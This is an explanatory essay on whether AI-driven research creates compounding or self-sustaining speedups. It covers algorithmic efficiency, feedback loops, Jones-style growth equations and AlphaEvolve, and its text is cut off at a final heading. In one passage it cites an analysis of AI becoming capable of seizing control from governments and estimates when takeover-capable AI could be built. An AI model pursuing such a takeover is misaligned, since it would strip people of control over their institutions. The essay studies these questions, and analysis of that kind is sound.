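# Compounding speedups in AI research: whether they need algorithmic improvements made by AI, and when loops of machines building machines stop compounding

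## How AI progress is made and how AI could speed it up

Artificial intelligence (AI) research and development is the work of building AI systems that can do more than their predecessors, or do as much at lower cost. People did nearly all of this work until recently, but the companies that build the most capable systems now give a growing part of it to those systems. According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If AI helps to build better AI, each improvement may bring the next one sooner. Progress might then speed up without limit, speed up for a while, or settle at a higher pace.

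### Better software, more and better chips

An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computer chips perform an enormous number of arithmetic operations to fit the model to data. Developers who want a better model can use more compute (computing power), which means more or better chips. They can also improve the software, meaning the algorithms, data and code, to get more out of the chips they already have.

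Both routes take labour, compute and time. Software researchers think up changes and code them, then have to test them on chips, because nobody can reliably predict which ideas will help a large model. Chip engineers need computers to design on, physical trials, and factories that take years to build. AI can do some of the labour on either route, but not yet all of it. Anthropic divides the labour into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting them). Anthropic says Claude already matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still falls well short of them in deciding which goals to pursue.

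Researchers measure software progress by the compute it saves. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

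Other estimates vary widely. The one researchers cite most, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Ho now guesses about tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. All these estimates are based on limited data because developers rarely disclose how much compute a model took.

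Calling these gains "algorithmic" also overstates the role of algorithms. Ho thinks most of the gain comes from better data. One technique, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

Some algorithmic progress depends on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They tested the period's main innovations on small models and could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding others from the literature. Much of the missing gain appears only as models grow. In their experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed 6.3-fold compared with an older design at 10<sup>15</sup>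 operations, and 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Their largest experiments used around 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and they extrapolated from there to 10<sup>23</sup>, so it is uncertain exactly how much of the gain depends on scale. Still, part of what looks like software progress may come from using bigger computers, and a developer with a fixed number of chips might not get that part.

### Three uses of compute

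*Training compute* trains a model, *experiment compute* tests ideas, and *inference compute* runs finished models, whether for customers or for the developer's own research.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips and uses 100 to train its next model, 600 for experiments and 300 for inference. Its researchers then find a method that doubles algorithmic efficiency. The developer can train the planned model on 50 chips and move the other 50 to experiments, or it can keep all 100 on training and get the model that would have taken 200 under the old method. Researchers call that 200 the *effective compute*, meaning training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. The 600 experiment chips won't necessarily support more experiments, because experiments may have to grow along with the models they inform.

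The small share for training in this example is realistic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in research compute spending in 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, they found 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and similar work. These are shares of money rather than of operations, and chips probably sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

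Inference for research is a new use of compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research. However, chips used to run AI workers are not available for the experiments those workers are supposed to run.

### Shapes of growth

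"Faster progress" can mean several things, and the difference is easiest to see in numbers. Each column below starts from 1.

| Year | Linear: add 1 each year | Exponential: double each year | Faster than exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 |

From the first year to the fifth, the yearly gain falls from 100% to 20% in the linear column, stays at 100% in the exponential column, and rises from 100% to 500% in the last column.

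Growth can also accelerate more steeply. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, the total passes every finite number before the end of the second year. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, quoted in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), call this a "Type II" growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every moment, as in the table. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a Type II curve can describe growth for at most a limited period, until something the model leaves out limits growth.

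AI's recent progress looks roughly exponential, but its inputs have grown exponentially too. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues show training compute rising four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and staff at the leading developers two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Growth that needs ever more people and chips from outside differs from growth in which AI progress itself speeds up further progress.

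### Four feedback loops

In a feedback loop, the output of one round becomes an input to the next. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three such loops in AI development. The first three entries below follow its account and rough timings, with slightly different names. The fourth comes from the economics of growth. A loop's *generation time* is the time from an improvement to its use in making the next one.

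- In the *software loop*, AI research labour and experiment compute go in, and better algorithms, data and code come out, which yield better AI on the same chips. A round takes about three months, the time it takes to train a leading model, and much less if developers only refine a model they have already trained.
- In the *chip-design loop*, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (manufacture) and ASML (chip-making machines), and out come chips that run more or better AI. A round takes many months: a factory can start on a new design within weeks, but matching the number of chips already in use takes it about a year.
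- In the *machine-production loop*, raw materials and the work of AI-directed robots and factories go in, and more chips, robots and factories come out. A round takes years, because a chip factory takes years to build.
- In the *investment loop*, the money that capable AI earns or attracts goes in, and more compute comes out, which yields more capable AI. A round takes perhaps a year when the developer can rent existing chips, and several years when someone has to build the factories and data centres first.

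The loops also speed each other up, since better chips let software researchers run more experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) focuses on the software loop because a better model can help develop its successor almost immediately, while better hardware usually has to wait for manufacturing and construction.

The investment loop is already operating. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Much of this money comes from investors, so the loop depends partly on their expectations of future profits. The loop also has less room to accelerate than it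 once did. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capital spending near $1 trillion a year already, and accelerating chip-building further from that level would require dramatic changes in the economy.

### Good's argument, and why economists doubt it

The idea that such a loop could run away goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

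To get from machines that "could design better machines" to an "explosion", the argument needs another premise. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed one in 2010, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Without such a premise, each machine might improve on the last by a smaller amount, and the gains could continue forever without amounting to an explosion.

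Economists have a particular reason to suspect this, which is that ideas get harder to find. Charles Jones gave the standard model in 1995. Let *A* be the stock of knowledge, which in AI can stand for algorithmic efficiency, and *L* the amount of research labour. The amount that researchers add to *A* each year, written *Ȧ*, is then

*Ȧ* = *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

Here λ sets how much discovery increases with the number of researchers (less than proportionately if they duplicate one another's work), and β sets how much harder discovery becomes as knowledge accumulates. With *L* fixed, *A* grows linearly if β is 1, because researchers add the same amount every year, and exponentially if β is 0. *A* grows faster than exponentially only if β is negative, meaning that knowledge makes further discovery easier by enough to raise *A*'s growth rate.

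Evidence from older industries counts against Good's argument. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) studied fields from agriculture to semiconductors and found that steady progress took an ever-growing research effort. Cunningham and colleagues summarise this result as a β well above zero. The semiconductor industry even had a feedback loop, because engineers have long designed new chips with tools that run on earlier ones, but it still needed more and more researchers to keep up its pace.

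But people did the research in all those fields, and the number of human researchers rises slowly. If AI does the research, *L* grows along with *A*. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Bloom's evidence shows how quickly ideas get harder to find, but not whether a workforce growing this fast would offset that difficulty. That depends on the *return to research* (*r*), the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

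Besides ideas getting harder to find, Chan and colleagues list three other limits on the speed of AI progress: experiments and training need compute and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps take time no matter how clever the researcher is, especially training runs of three months or longer. Anthropic has already run into a similar bottleneck, when Claude began producing much more code and the people who review it could not keep up.

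### What "recursive self-improvement" means

This is usually called *recursive self-improvement*, a term that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s while extending Good's argument. Writers now use it in at least three ways. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, observe in a note that Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply it to any feedback in which a model's capabilities help produce better models. Some writers reserve it for full automation, and others for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

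The term's meaning varies even in discussions of a single company. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to Anthropic's report of early signs that AI was "contributing to speeding up" AI research. A month later, an Anthropic essay defined it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and said no one had reached that point yet. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the essay, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, full autonomy, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI companies. Usage also varies in the technical literature. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, covers everything from systems that revise their own answers to systems that conduct AI research, and criticizes the field's vocabulary for not distinguishing these goals.

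Each of the three meanings can hold without the others. The semiconductor industry has had feedback for decades without an explosion. A fully automated laboratory could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than its workforce. And progress could accelerate while people kept some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore drop the term and ask whether there is a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising while inputs from outside the loop (human labour and, in a software-only loop, compute) stay fixed. *Full automation* is a clear enough name for the second meaning. "Any feedback" is too broad to be useful, and two narrower terms work better. A *lasting speedup* is a gain that every later AI system inherits, whether or not it makes further gains come faster. A *self-feeding speedup* raises the rate at which further gains arrive,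 because its product is an input to the next round.

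## Speedups that last and speedups that produce further speedups

People use "compounding" to mean that an improvement persists, that improvements multiply one another, that one improvement makes later ones come sooner, or that the rate of growth keeps rising. Evidence for any one of these is not evidence for the rest.

The weakest claim about a speedup is that it lasts. An algorithm that raises efficiency by 30% this year will still raise it by 30% in five years, as long as developers keep using it and it still suits their models. But Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that algorithms that work well for GPT-2 might work badly for the far larger GPT-4, so some gains probably fade as training runs grow.

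Improvements that persist usually multiply. Two 10% gains produce a 21% improvement rather than 20%, because the second applies to a system that is already 10% better. Ten such gains produce a 159% improvement. If the gains arrive at a steady pace, growth is exponential, but researchers still take as long to find the tenth gain as the first, so multiplication alone doesn't make research faster.

A self-feeding speedup produces further speedups. For example, if a team finds a way to run its experiments in half the time, it will probably make its next discovery sooner.

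The growth rate keeps rising only if a series of such gains outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In an essay on how quickly AI could become powerful enough to seize control from governments, Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether each doubling of AI research labour would take less time than the one before.

### A test for feedback

A gain feeds back if the next gain would have taken longer to find without it. Suppose a team finds a better way to order its training data in March and a better training algorithm in June. The new ordering is a lasting speedup either way, but it is also self-feeding only if the team would have found the algorithm later without it, say in July. The next gain has to be a different one, because a team that loses an easy discovery can simply make it again.

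The test compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, not with the past. Progress can slow down even when every gain feeds back, if ideas get harder to find faster than the feedback helps. It can also speed up without feedback if a company hires more researchers or buys more chips. Burtsev (2026) concludes from a mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI progress is amplifying itself. A graph of capabilities over time therefore can't show whether this is happening.

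Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial that measures how much extra AI capability adds to researchers' productivity. A company could, for example, give some of its researchers the newest model and the others the previous one. Existing surveys mostly ask researchers how much faster they work with AI than without it, so the answers reflect the total gain from AI so far and don't show how much the latest improvement contributed.

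### Three laboratories

To see when the distinction matters and how much, suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, and three laboratories depart from this trend in different ways.

- Lab A finds a single improvement that raises efficiency by 30% at the start. Its research continues at the normal speed.
- Lab B gets a tool that permanently doubles the speed of its research. It now makes a normal year's progress every six months, so its efficiency rises ninefold a year.
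- Lab C starts at the normal speed, but its results make its own research faster. Its research speed rises by 20% a year, so it makes 1 normal year's progress in the first year, 1.2 in the second, 1.44 in the third and so on.

The table gives efficiency at the end of each year as a multiple of where it started.

| End of year | No change | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.9 | 9 | 3 |
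| 3 | 27 | 35 | 729 | 55 |
| 5 | 243 | 316 | 59,000 | 3,550 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 2,843 | 4.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 8 | 6,561 | 8,529 | 43 million | 74 million |

Lab A stays 30% ahead of a laboratory with no change, which is a constant lead of just under three months. Lab B's lead grows by a year every year. Lab C looks ordinary in its first year. It starts working faster than lab B in its fifth year and overtakes it about eight months into year eight.

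The test applies to individual gains, not to whole labs. Lab A's improvement fails it because later discoveries come no sooner. Lab B's tool passes because every later discovery would take twice as long without it. But the algorithms that lab B finds with the tool fail, because they don't make its research faster. Lab B therefore speeds up once and then continues at a constant rate. Lab C is the only one where each year's progress speeds up the next year's.

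Even so, lab B is ahead for more than seven years. At the end of year four it is 18 times as efficient as lab C. By the time lab C catches up, both have improved more than 20-million-fold. If algorithms have less room for improvement than that, lab C never takes the lead. A large speedup that doesn't produce further speedups can thus matter more, for years, than a modest one that does. For anyone planning for the next five years, the size of the first speedup may be a more urgent question than whether it leads to more.

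The example treats lab C's 20% as given, but the figure would depend on how much the lab had already achieved and how hard the remaining problems were. It also assumes that lab B can double its research speed without running short of chips for experiments.

In Burtsev's model, progress depends on ordinary research productivity, the difficulty of the remaining problems, and feedback from AI gains made half a year earlier. Higher ordinary productivity speeds up progress, as in lab B, without changing whether gains amplify one another. Burtsev also tried a case where feedback was too weak for gains to amplify one another. The feedback still brought artificial general intelligence forward from 24 years to about 21, and superintelligence from 96 years to 74. Burtsev chose most of the inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but they show that weak feedback can add up over a long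 period.

Greenblatt and Mallen reach a similar conclusion in their analysis of risk. They estimate that if AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040, there is a 75% chance that developers could build AI capable of taking over without first using AI to expand chip production more than tenfold. One way they include is a one-time acceleration of software progress that is large enough to produce such an AI without an explosive feedback loop.

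### AlphaEvolve: a small gain and a useful tool

Real improvements are harder to classify than hypothetical ones. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has improved the training of the Gemini language models it runs on. An engineer gives it a program to improve and an automatic way to score the result. Gemini then proposes changes to the code, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version. It stores the programs in a database and uses some of them as examples in later prompts, so new proposals build on earlier successes.

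Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up one of the kernels used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, and this one multiplies large matrices. The chip does the multiplication in blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, had AlphaEvolve optimise for half of the shapes, and tested the result on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule that human experts had written, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

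A kernel that is 23% faster takes about 19% less time to run. Since this saved only 1% of training time overall, the kernel took up only about a twentieth of training time.

The gain lasts because the new kernel saves time on every Gemini model that Google trains with it. But it does little to produce further speedups. Without the kernel, a three-month training run would take about a day longer, Google would have slightly less compute to spare for experiments, and the next discovery might come about 1% later.

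AlphaEvolve itself does much better on the test. It cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from several months to days according to Novikov and colleagues, or from weeks to days according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). If Google lost the tool, its engineers would need far longer to find the next improvement of this kind. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system at Meta. On one kernel, most of the configurations tested ran 1.2 to 2 times as fast, and development time fell from weeks to hours. In both cases, research time fell by a much larger proportion than running time on the chip.

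So AlphaEvolve resembles lab B's tool. It would resemble lab C if its discoveries made the next version much better at discovery. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say that a round of feedback takes months. They also suggest strengthening the feedback by training future Gemini models to achieve unaided what today's models achieve only as part of AlphaEvolve. Each new AlphaEvolve would then start from a better model.

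A speedup's size is a poor guide to whether it will produce further speedups. Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That is a far bigger improvement than the 1% saving on Gemini, but if Klarna's model does no AI research, the doubling will not help anyone find the next improvement. Even a tiny saving on Gemini, by contrast, goes to a company that uses AI to develop AI.

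### Chips, data, inventions and assistants

A faster chip leads to further speedups only if its owner uses the extra speed for research. Whitfill and Wu measure how many experiments a developer can run at close to the size of its best model by dividing its research compute by its training compute. A developer with 600 chips for experiments and 100 for training can run six such experiments for each model it trains. If it replaces all its chips with ones twice as fast and trains a model of the same size, it can run twelve. If it instead trains a better model that needs twice the compute, it can still run only six at the new scale.

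AlphaEvolve's early work on chips also shows why the test has to include what would have happened without the AI. In 2025 the system removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's upcoming AI chips. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that other design software, used at a later stage, found the same improvement independently, so the chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. Google has since come to use the system regularly to design its chips. It took two days to find better rules for managing a chip's fast memory, or cache, a task that had previously taken people months. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much faster the resulting chips are.

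**A cleaned dataset** is closer to lab A's improvement. Removing spam and duplicates from a collection of web pages helps every model trained on it, but developers can remove the same spam only once. Cunningham and colleagues say that this kind of filtering "seems to be a one-time boost". They are more hopeful about data used later in training, such as practice tasks with automatic marking. Developers can keep making more of this data, and AI can help design it. A better model could then produce better tasks for its successor.

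The transformer was at first only a speedup that lasts, but it now also produces further speedups. When it was invented in 2017, no AI system could do useful AI research. Translation programs built on transformers translated better, but they didn't help anyone find the next algorithm. Today's coding agents use the same design and help with AI research, which would slow down considerably without it.

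An equation from Whitfill and Wu captures this change. They write the labour available for research as

*L* = *H* + *A* × *K* / *c*

Here *H* is the number of human researchers, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the inference compute available for research, and *c* is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. The equation assumes that an AI researcher can fully replace a human one. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers.

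How much a better algorithm speeds up further research depends on how much of the research AI already does. If a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and AI systems that do the work of another 10, doubling the quality of its algorithms lets AI do the work of 20, which raises total research labour by about 1%. If AI already does the work of 1,000 people, the same discovery raises total labour by 50%. If AI can't do research at all, the discovery adds no research labour. The same algorithm may therefore produce a lasting speedup with little further effect in one year, but large further speedups a few years later.

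**A coding assistant of fixed quality** passes the test the same way lab B's tool does. It makes every later improvement come sooner but never gets better itself, so research speeds up only once. That one-time effect may be large. Cunningham and colleagues collect self-reports in which technical workers surveyed by METR put their productivity at 1.4 to 2 times normal, and Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview put theirs at about 4 times. They think the highest figure is very likely too high. Research as a whole also speeds up less than the people doing it, because labour is only one of its inputs.

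If the company instead replaces its assistant with a better one each year, its research speed keeps rising, as in lab C. Whether that counts as feedback depends on where the better assistants come from. The company has its own feedback loop if it builds them itself, and it is part of a larger loop if it buys them and its discoveries help the seller build the next one. Burtsev's model allows for the larger kind of loop, since laboratories that learn from one another can amplify their combined progress even though none of them could do so alone.

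### Why feedback fades

Speedups that strongly accelerate further progress at first may later stop doing so. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others. They argue that this would produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then slows again.

Some improvements have a low limit. If a kernel uses 50% of a chip's theoretical computing power, the best possible kernel is only twice as fast. Suppose AI removes half of the remaining waste in each round. The kernel goes from 50% to 75%, then to 87.5% and then to about 94%, so its speed rises by 50%, 17% and 7%. A better AI might get through the rounds more quickly, but the total speedup could never exceed a factor of two. Other kinds of improvement have much more room. For example, the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold.

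Burtsev's model also has a ceiling, and research in it becomes ever harder as AI nears the limit of a given approach. That difficulty must eventually outweigh feedback of any fixed strength, but the progress made before then remains. In one of Burtsev's illustrative cases, gains amplify one another only weakly and stop doing so well before artificial general intelligence arrives, yet it still arrives after about 13 years instead of 24.

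The other reason is that training a model involves several kinds of work, and AI may speed up only some of them. Cunningham and colleagues consider two processes that are both necessary and whose compute costs add up. Since efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed, overall efficiency *A* follows from the efficiency of each process:

1/*A* = 1/*A*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*A*<sub>2</sub>

Suppose both processes start with an efficiency of 2, so each uses half a unit of compute and together they use one unit. AI can't improve the first process, but it doubles the efficiency of the second every round.

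| Round | Cost of process 1 | Cost of process 2 | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Gain in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.563 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.531 | 1.88 | 6% |

AI improves the second process equally well in every round, but the overall gain per round shrinks from 33% to 6%. Efficiency can never exceed 2, because the first process always takes half a unit. At the start, a 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After four rounds, the same improvement raises it by only 0.06%. The feedback also weakens, because AI gets better at research only as overall efficiency improves. When overall efficiency stalls, AI stops getting better at improving the second process.

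In practice, people would keep improving the first process. Suppose they triple its efficiency every year, and that the second process had also been improving at that rate before AI took it over. Once AI has reduced the resources the second process needs to almost nothing, overall efficiency again triples every year, but it stays twice as high as it would have been. The speedup fed back strongly for a while, then became a one-off improvement like lab A's.

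AlphaEvolve's kernel is an extreme case, because it accounted for only about 5% of Gemini's training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. To save more, Google has to speed up the rest of training, and its prospects for doing so depend on which parts AI can work on.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with new model architectures, which take many resources to test. AlphaEvolve fits this pattern because it works only on problems where a program can score solutions automatically. If AI improves only the parts of the work that take few resources to check, the other parts will account for a growing share of the resources still needed.

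One spurt of progress can follow another if AI learns to improve the part that was holding progress back, or if a new architecture opens up more room for improvement. Burtsev's model can produce several periods of amplification in this way, each ending as the opportunities of one approach run out.

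## When a feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Economists have an exact condition for when feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It depends on assumptions about how quickly gains come into use and how many researchers can work at once, and critics have challenged both.

### The condition for acceleration

For a developer with a fixed number of chips, Chan and colleagues start from Jones's equation for the growth of knowledge:

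*dA*/*dt* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>

*A* again stands for algorithmic efficiency, and *dA*/*dt* is its rise per unit of time. *E*, research effort, replaces *L* and includes work by both AI systems and people. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 52% rather than 100%. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.8 and effort stays the same, each doubling of *A* cuts its percentage growth rate by 43%.

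*E* depends on hiring while people do the research, but after full automation it depends on *A*. If *A* measures how efficiently finished models run, doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* doubles too. If *A* measures training efficiency, doubling it produces more capable AI researchers, not more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that *E* rises in proportion to capability, which they call "potentially questionable". The assumption could be too cautious, since a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

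Either way, *E* = *k* × *A*, where *k* is a constant. Putting this into the equation and dividing both sides by *A* gives

growth rate of *A* = *k*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

As *A* grows, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. The return to research, *r*, is the ratio λ/β, so growth accelerates when *r* is above 1.

To keep the growth rate steady while *A* doubles, research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, effort has to grow 2.5-fold each time *A* doubles. Full automation only doubles effort, so growth slows down. If β is 0.4, effort only has to grow 1.6-fold, so the doubling from full automation is more than enough and growth speeds up.

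Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition by a method that also works for more complicated loops. They trace every path by which *A* affects its own improvement, multiply the elasticities along each path, and add the products. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the total is above 1. In the equation above, *A* affects discovery directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and through the number of AI researchers, with an elasticity of 1 × λ. The total is 1 − β + λ, which is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

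Because the elasticities along a path multiply, one low elasticity can stop the acceleration. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the total is 0.6 + (1 − 0.4) = 1.2. If a 1% rise in efficiency adds only 0.5% to useful research effort, perhaps because AI can't do some of the work, the path through the researchers contributes only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The total falls to 0.9, and growth slows down.

### Doubling times above and below the threshold

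The table shows how many months each successive doubling of efficiency takes if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling after full automation takes 12 months.

| Doubling | β = 0.8 (*r* = 0.75) | β = 0.6 (*r* = 1) | β = 0.4 (*r* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 13.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 15.8 | 12 | 9.1 |
| 4th | 18.2 | 12 | 7.9 |
| 11th | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| First ten together | 242 | 120 | 70 |

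Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. That takes 20 years if *r* is 0.75, ten years if it is 1, and less than six years if it is 1.5. Progress never stops below the threshold, but each doubling takes longer than the one before, by about 15% when *r* is 0.75.

For the first five years or so, a loop with *r* slightly above the threshold of 1, which will eventually explode, may look much like one with *r* slightly below it, which will eventually fade. If β is 0.65, *r* is 0.92 and five doublings take 64 months. If β is 0.55, *r* is 1.09 and they take 56 months. Published estimates of *r* for AI software range from well below 1 to well above it, so they don't establish whether its loop would explode or fade.

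The length of the first doubling also matters a lot. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and that each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, based on averages from a study of three AI fields. Under these assumptions, progress becomes ten times as fast as today within about 17 months.

Human population growth once accelerated in this way. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they also came up with better ways to farm. Population growth has since slowed.

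### Why efficiency cannot become infinite

If *r* is 1.5, the doubling times in the table shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 93 months, so the equation, taken literally, describes a Type II explosion. The 51st doubling would take less than nine hours.

No laboratory could follow that curve to the end, because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and hardware speed is limited. Chan and colleagues also point out that economists have tested such equations on growth rates of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion. *r* must also eventually fall below 1, as software approaches the limit of what a given set of chips can do.

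Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford who has studied the mathematics of these loops, notes that an accelerating curve might fit reality for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capabilities. In the table's fastest case, 20 doublings take 87 months and make AI about a million times as efficient. If a limit took hold only after that, it would prevent infinite growth, but most of the acceleration would already have happened.

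Ord adds that some measures of AI could become infinite without anything impossible happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on some kind of task, that average would be infinite, but its success rate would only have reached 100%. An infinite score wouldn't mean infinite intelligence, because the system could still be poor at everything else.

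### Feedback below the threshold

A loop with *r* below 1 can't keep accelerating by itself, but it amplifies anything else that speeds up research. Suppose a laboratory with a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.8 permanently doubles its research productivity. If its research workforce stayed the same size, its algorithms would eventually be 2.4 times better (1.25 doublings) than they would otherwise have been.

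If AI does the research, those 1.25 doublings of efficiency also bring 1.25 doublings of research effort. Since *r* is 0.75, the extra effort yields another 0.94 doublings of efficiency, which bring more effort and yield another 0.70, and so on. The gains add up to 5 doublings, or a 32-fold improvement. In general, if productivity rises *m*-fold, efficiency eventually rises by a factor of

*m*<sup>1/β</sup> without feedback, or *m*<sup>1/(β(1−*r*))</sup> with feedback

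Feedback therefore multiplies the number of doublings gained by 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 4 when it is 0.75 and 10 when it is 0.9. The full effect takes a long time to appear. After five years, the laboratory in the example would be about 6 times ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and after ten years about 10 times ahead.

If compute keeps growing, the same factor applies to the growth rate itself. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson estimates how much faster software would improve if AI did all the research but the loop stayed below the threshold. The AI workforce would grow faster than today's human one, because compute grows faster than developers can hire people. Feedback would then speed up progress further, in proportion to 1/(1 − *r*), where his *r* covers only research labour and not experiments. Using his quick best guesses for the inputs, he finds that software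 would improve 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and growing compute for the rest, AI as a whole would improve about 2.1 times as fast.

Full automation might also speed up progress suddenly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats this jump separately from any acceleration that follows. It argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress will be much faster than today even before any feedback.

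Such a jump, like lab B's tool, can matter for years even if the loop then fades. Suppose a laboratory doubles its algorithmic efficiency once a year, and automation then makes its research five times as fast. If λ is 0.6, that requires a workforce about 15 times as large. If *r* is 0.75, the laboratory makes as much progress in the first year as it used to make in 4 years. It makes 2.6 years' worth in the second year and 1.9 in the third, and takes more than five years to slow to its old pace. Davidson credits Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automation would speed up AI progress even without an explosion.

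### The time one trip round the loop takes

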